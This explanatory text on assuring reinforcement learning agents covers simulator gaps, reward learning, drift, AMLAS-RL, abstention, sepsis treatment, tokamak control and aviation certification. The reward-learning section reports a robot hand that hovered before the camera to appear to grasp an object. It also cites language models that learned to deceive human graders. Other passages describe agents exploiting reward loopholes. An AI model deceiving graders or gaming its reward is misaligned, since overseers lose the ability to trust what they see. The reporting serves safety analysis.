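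### From simulator to machine

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki notes that simulators supply unlimited training data very quickly and that an agent's mistakes in them do no harm. But the agent also learns the simulator's errors, so it may do worse on a real machine.

OpenAI measured this gap in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), using a robot hand that had to turn a block to one requested position after another without dropping it. The researchers trained an actor and a critic with PPO entirely in simulation, and capped each test at 50 successes. The agent averaged 43 successes in the simulator and 19 on the real hand. If all turns were equally difficult, these averages would imply a failure rate of about 0.6% per turn in simulation and 4.6% in reality, almost eight times as high.

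That agent had trained on many versions of the simulator, with random changes to properties such as friction, the weight of the block and the delay before each movement. This technique, called domain randomisation, is meant to make reality look like one more variation to the agent. An agent trained without it averaged 1.1 successes on the real hand, failing nearly one time in two.

Varied training also helps with mistaken goals. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. The original levels already varied in layout, obstacles and appearance, but not in the coin's position. A designer who had thought of this could have fixed it easily, so varied training, like a hazard list, depends on the designer anticipating what matters. Wide variation can also lower performance in any single environment, since the agent's behaviour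 has to suit many.

### Learning the reward from people

If designers can't write down what they want, they may still recognise it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, asked which was better, and trained a network to predict the answers. If R is the network's total reward for a clip, the model assumes that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

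If A scores one point more than B, for example, people should prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts R until these probabilities fit the recorded choices, and the agent then maximises R. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although a reward function for a backflip would be hard to write.

The learned reward reflects what the judges could see. In one of the team's tasks, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite more recent work in which language models learned to deceive human graders.

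The network is also least accurate for behaviour unlike anything in the clips, and an agent that maximises R tends towards such behaviour. The predicted reward can then keep rising while people's satisfaction falls, much as Schweisthal and colleagues found when they selected answers by score. Engineers can limit how far the policy moves from its starting point or collect new comparisons as it changes. Both reduce the error, but neither helps when the judges can't tell good work from bad.

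### Noticing unfamiliar conditions

Another remedy is to let the agent act only in familiar conditions. A detector scores how unfamiliar each state is, for example by its distance from the training data or by how much several critics disagree about it, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The dissertation's data-span rule is a simple detector of this kind. Qi and colleagues recommend checking for unfamiliar inputs as soon as the agent receives them, and asking a person to confirm the action when the agent's confidence drops.

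The threshold is hard to set. With a false alarm rate of 1% per month, a pipeline agent would raise three or four false alarms in 30 years, which is tolerable for one pipe. An operator with 1,000 pipes would get about ten a month, and staff may start to ignore them. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes.

A situation can also be dangerous without looking unfamiliar. The CoinRun test levels contained the same coins, walls and enemies as the training levels, so a detector that looked for strange images might not have flagged them. A detector is even less likely to catch reward hacking, because an agent that found a loophole in training has already seen the states involved many times. Detectors are more useful against new sensor faults or unfamiliar weather, which make the inputs look different.

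### Retraining as conditions drift

Some environments change gradually. Gas from a new field may corrode a pipe faster, or customers may change their habits. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki proposes retraining on recent records, but the operator first has to notice the change.

Suppose drift lowers the average monthly reward by a quarter of its month-to-month standard deviation. An operator with one pipe needs about 99 months of records, or more than eight years, to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% false alarm rate. With 100 similar pipes that vary independently, one month is enough. Drift is therefore much easier to manage in a large fleet than in a single installation, however good the algorithm is.

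The operator also has to decide how far back the training records should go. If the true average falls steadily by 1% of a standard deviation each month, an average over the last 12 months is slightly out of date but very noisy, with a standard error of 29% of a standard deviation. An average over 60 months has a standard error of only 13% but lags behind the true average by 30% of a standard deviation. The best compromise is a window of about 27 months, which still gives an estimate that is typically wrong by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. If conditions change faster, the best window is shorter and the error is larger.

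If the agent never takes an action, the new records also can't show whether that action has become worthwhile, so the operator may need to keep some variety in the agent's choices where that is safe. Retraining can't correct a flawed reward. An agent that has found a loophole will fill the new records with highly rewarded examples of exploiting it, and the next policy will learn from those.

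## Making the case for deployment

An operator has to decide whether to deploy an agent. The evidence might include a lower bound on its return, a failure rate from test runs, a shield against known hazards and a proof about a simplified model. Each rests on different assumptions. An assurance case is a structured argument from such evidence to the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

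When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses a common definition, under which the argument must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. For the pipeline, the main claim might be that the agent may schedule maintenance on one type of pipe for a year. That would depend on narrower claims, for example that failures are rare, the simulator behaves like the pipe and staff can take over. Writing these down shows which ones lack evidence. The claim about the simulator would have none, because Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki had no data from a real pipeline.

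### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

The original AMLAS process has six stages and applies to supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it into AMLAS-RL, for agents that learn by interaction. They demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in zones that may damage its cargo.

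Stage 1 defines the system, its surroundings and its safety requirements. A hazard study of the vehicle produced three:

1. It reaches the goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions.
2. It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
3. It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

Stage 2 turns these into requirements for the learned component. For an image classifier, these requirements are usually acceptable error rates for single images, but an agent's actions are hard to judge one at a time because their effects depend on what follows. This agent controls the whole vehicle, so the requirements carry over unchanged. The team also flags requirements that conflict with reaching the goal quickly, since the reward function will have to balance them against speed.

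Stage 3 differs most from the original AMLAS. A supervised project specifies its data sets at this stage, but a reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, so the project needs plans for training, internal testing and verification instead. The simulator has to meet AMLAS's standards for data, which means it should match the conditions of use, be accurate and cover the whole operating environment. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers so that they can't tune the agent to pass.

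In Stage 4 the developers design the reward, train the agent and run their own tests. They used DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions such as wheel speeds. In Stage 5 the verification team ran random missions and missions that began 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It then used 5,000 more runs to estimate a simplified Markov model of the vehicle, and checked the requirements on that model with the program PRISM.

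| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 | at most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Simplified model | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The agent met every requirement on average but failed two when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore send it back to Stage 3 instead of clearing it for deployment. In Stage 6, they would have tested it within the full delivery system and logged the sequence of events before each failure. A log of single decisions would often miss the cause, because the agent may make the mistake many steps before the collision.

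The example shows the value of a verification team that looks for problems, but the passing results are weaker evidence than they appear. A vehicle with a true success rate of only 59% would still reach its goal in at least 60.2% of 1,000 test missions more than a fifth of the time. The second requirement sets a limit for every mission, but the tests report only an average, so many missions may have exceeded it.

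Two printed formulas contain errors that a reviewer should catch. The vehicle's state is coded 2 after a collision and 3 at the goal, but the properties for PRISM swap the codes, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the agent for hitting the obstacle. The results suggest that the program itself was correct, but a model checker checks only the property an engineer enters, so someone has to compare the formulas with the requirements.

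### When the agent should decline to act

An agent doesn't have to be good everywhere if it can recognise where it isn't and leave those decisions to someone else. The dissertation's agent hands over only when its filters bar every action. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use a more informative signal, which is disagreement between policies that look about equally good. Their method covers a single choice between two options, such as whether to treat a patient:

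1. Using half of the training records, find the policy with the best estimated outcome.
2. Keep every other policy whose estimate is nearly as good, allowing for noise.
3. Make each of these abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. Using the other half, pick the abstaining policy with the highest score.

In the last step, abstaining earns the average outcome of the two options plus a small bonus p. Suppose p is 0.05, and a patient's chance of recovery is 0.62 with treatment and 0.58 without. Abstaining then scores 0.65, more than either option. If the chances were 0.80 and 0.40, abstaining would still score 0.65, but the policy should treat because treatment scores 0.80. The policy should therefore abstain only when the two options differ by less than 2p, which is 0.10 here.

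With the bonus counted, the proven limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of records. Quadrupling the records then cuts the limit to about a quarter instead of half.

When a new policy abstains, Sawarni and colleagues let the old one decide. They use separate records to calculate a lower confidence bound on the new policy's improvement over the old one, and accept the new policy for deployment only if that bound is above zero. Abstaining makes this test easier to pass because cases left to the old policy add no noise to the comparison.

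Suppose a new rule would change the treatment of all 1,000 patients in the test records. On average, it improves the outcome by 0.2 for a fifth of them and makes no difference for the rest. The estimate of each patient's improvement has a standard deviation of 1. The average improvement across all patients is 0.04, but its 95% lower bound is about −0.01, so the rule fails. If the rule abstains for the four fifths it doesn't benefit on average, the overall average is still 0.04 and the lower bound rises to about +0.02.

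The researchers tried five sizes of bonus and allowed each a 1% error rate, which keeps the total at 5%. They report that the method accepted a worse policy at most 5% of the time over more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data. Each setting had only 100 repetitions, too few to measure its error rate precisely. With 1,000 or more records, the method found improvements more often than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method that never abstains did better.

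The guarantee assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had a reasonable chance of receiving either option. The confidence bound is also approximate, because it assumes the average improvement follows a bell curve.

Fallback is more complicated when decisions come in sequence. If A_old is the advantage of an action under the old policy, then

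J(new) − J(old) = average over the new policy's episodes of Σ γᵗ A_old(sₜ, aₜ)

In states where the old policy decides, the advantages average to zero. The whole difference in performance between the combination and the old policy therefore comes from the new policy's overrides, and the combination is at least as good as the old policy if no override has a negative advantage. A late hand-over can still do harm. If a pipeline agent postpones coating until the wall is nearly gone and only then calls the crew, the crew has only poor options left. The formula counts that loss in the advantages for the months of postponement.

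The formula also assumes that the fallback performs as well as it did before the agent was deployed. That is a safe assumption if the fallback is a program, but people lose practice when the agent does the task for them.

### Handing over to a person

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns in a conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and advises regulators to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

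Air France Flight 447 is the best-known case of a failed hand-over from automation to a human pilot. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the hand-over, killing all 228 people on board.

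One accident can't show how often people fail, but experiments point to the same weakness. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) turned off the automation for 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments, which are the skills pilots need in an unfamiliar situation.

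Skills can also fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the system, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop.

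Whether a person should take over from the agent depends heavily on how much time they have. A pipeline engineer who receives an unusual case has days to inspect the pipe and ask colleagues, and may well decide better than the agent. A person with only seconds probably won't, so an automatic fallback such as a safe shutdown is a better choice. If the assurance case relies on people, the operator should test them too, using simulated hand-overs. Leaving them some ordinary decisions would also keep them in practice.

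### Treating sepsis

Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki named sepsis treatment as her next application. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages the body's own organs. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and adjust them as the patient's condition changes. Hospitals keep detailed records of these decisions, but nobody has a simulator of a septic patient that is accurate enough to test a policy.

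The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They sorted intensive-care patients into 750 states and learned a policy that chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the policy would have chosen.

That pattern doesn't show that the policy would save lives. Doctors often give an unusually high dose because the patient is dying, so patients whose dose was far from the recommended one may die more often regardless of the dose's effect. Omer Gottesman and colleagues had warned in the same year that such comparisons, and importance sampling on hospital records, can be badly misleading. Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense.

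Some of the AI Clinician's original team later worked with safety engineers to build part of an assurance case for it. Paul Festor and colleagues (2022) defined four kinds of hazardous decision and found that the AI Clinician made three of them less often than doctors did, with no significant difference in the fourth. They then changed the reward and trained a safer version. Their work addresses known hazards but doesn't establish whether patients would live longer.

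The largest recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addresses a narrower question. For patients already on norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, its policy decides each hour only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. OVISS trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

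The learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of the outside patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and would usually have given it when the norepinephrine dose was lower. Its reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The reward combines survival with measures such as blood pressure and organ function, so the 31 points can't be converted into a number of lives saved. In a separate analysis, care that matched the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

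Testing the rule on so many outside hospitals is a strength. But under the rule, at least 5,700 of those patients would have received a drug their doctors never gave them, so the records can't show directly how they would have fared. Even when the rule and the doctors both chose vasopressin, they started it in the same hour for only 14% of patients. Such small overlap makes importance sampling fragile, and the interval ran from −48 to 129 among the 628 patients from the original hospitals.

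The link with mortality also depended on choices in the analysis. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. In the largest group of hospitals, the odds ratio was 0.87 after adjusting for differences between hospitals and intensive-care units, and its interval just included 1, or no effect.

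An unrecorded influence could also explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that it would need to raise both the chance of following the rule and the chance of the outcome by a little over 45%. A more attentive medical team might have that effect, since it would notice trouble earlier, start vasopressin earlier and do many other things better. They mention this possibility in the paper.

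Other evidence is mixed. ICU Management & Practice (2025) describes observational data in which starting vasopressin within six hours was associated with 31% lower odds of death. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that what matters is how ill patients are when they start the drug, not the exact timing. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. The two main trials, VASST and VANISH, had about 780 and 410 patients. Detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%, roughly what an odds ratio of 0.81 implies, takes about 2,900 patients, so those trials could easily have missed it.

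The evidence from OVISS is good enough to justify a randomised trial, but not to change treatment without one. OVISS was not a prospective trial, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before doctors use it at the bedside. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce the model in real clinical settings. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, told CHEST Physician that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

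### Controlling a fusion plasma

An actor-critic agent has already controlled the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for fusion research. *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, describes a learned controller for the Swiss tokamak TCV. The controller sets the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

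The researchers trained the agent entirely in a physics simulator. The critic was a large network, but only the actor runs on the machine, and they kept it small enough to respond in time. They varied uncertain physical properties during training and penalised the agent for approaching the machine's limits. In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. The network then held the plasma in a range of shapes, and in one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel.

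Simulation results justified trying the controller on the real machine, though no theorem guaranteed that it would work there. Confidence in it came from the experiments that followed. Failure was tolerable because TCV's plasmas last a few seconds and a research tokamak of this size is built to survive losing one, which also happens under conventional control. The same evidence would not be enough for ITER, the much larger reactor under construction in France, where a sudden loss of plasma could cause serious damage.

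Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024) used an approach closer to offline learning on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They fitted a model to records of past experiments and used it to train an actor-critic agent that avoids a common plasma instability. The agent then worked in real experiments, though only a few were run.

The tokamak teams could justify deployment more easily than the sepsis researchers, even though their agents act without anyone approving each decision. The physics of the magnetic field is well understood, and instruments show within seconds whether the plasma behaved as the simulator predicted. If it didn't, the team can correct the simulator and run another pulse. The sepsis researchers have none of these advantages. A policy's results take weeks to appear, no single patient's outcome shows whether the treatment was right, and the patient bears the consequences of a mistake.

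### What aviation regulators will accept

Aviation has the most detailed plans for certifying machine learning, but so far they mostly defer reinforcement learning. The main industry standard in preparation is SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). According to an August 2025 presentation of the draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the first issue is limited to "Non-adaptive ML in supervised mode, and up to DAL C".

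Development assurance levels (DALs) run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. The first issue therefore excludes reinforcement learning for any function and all machine learning for the two most critical levels. The committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, with reinforcement learning to follow in a second issue. EUROCAE, the European standards body involved, lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

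"Non-adaptive" means that the model stops learning before it enters service, as a frozen policy does. Slides from the FAA (2024) make the same distinction between "learned AI" and "learning AI". The draft standard still excludes a frozen policy if it was trained by reinforcement learning. An engineer could train a second network to copy the policy's decisions, which would technically be supervised learning, but the labels would come from the policy, so the copy would be no safer than the original.

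EASA is following the same order. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it says respond to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover "supervised and unsupervised machine learning", with an extension to reinforcement learning planned.

On 3 June 2026 the agency published a draft of its third concept paper on AI and took comments on it until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning to the techniques covered, along with "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The draft has no legal force, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) quotes the draft's statement that it "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

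The delay reflects a technical problem as well as slow procedure. Conventional certification involves tracing each line of code to a requirement, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, describes how it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence. A company that wants to fly a learned controller can use the European draft to plan what evidence to gather, but there is no finished standard for certifying reinforcement learning.
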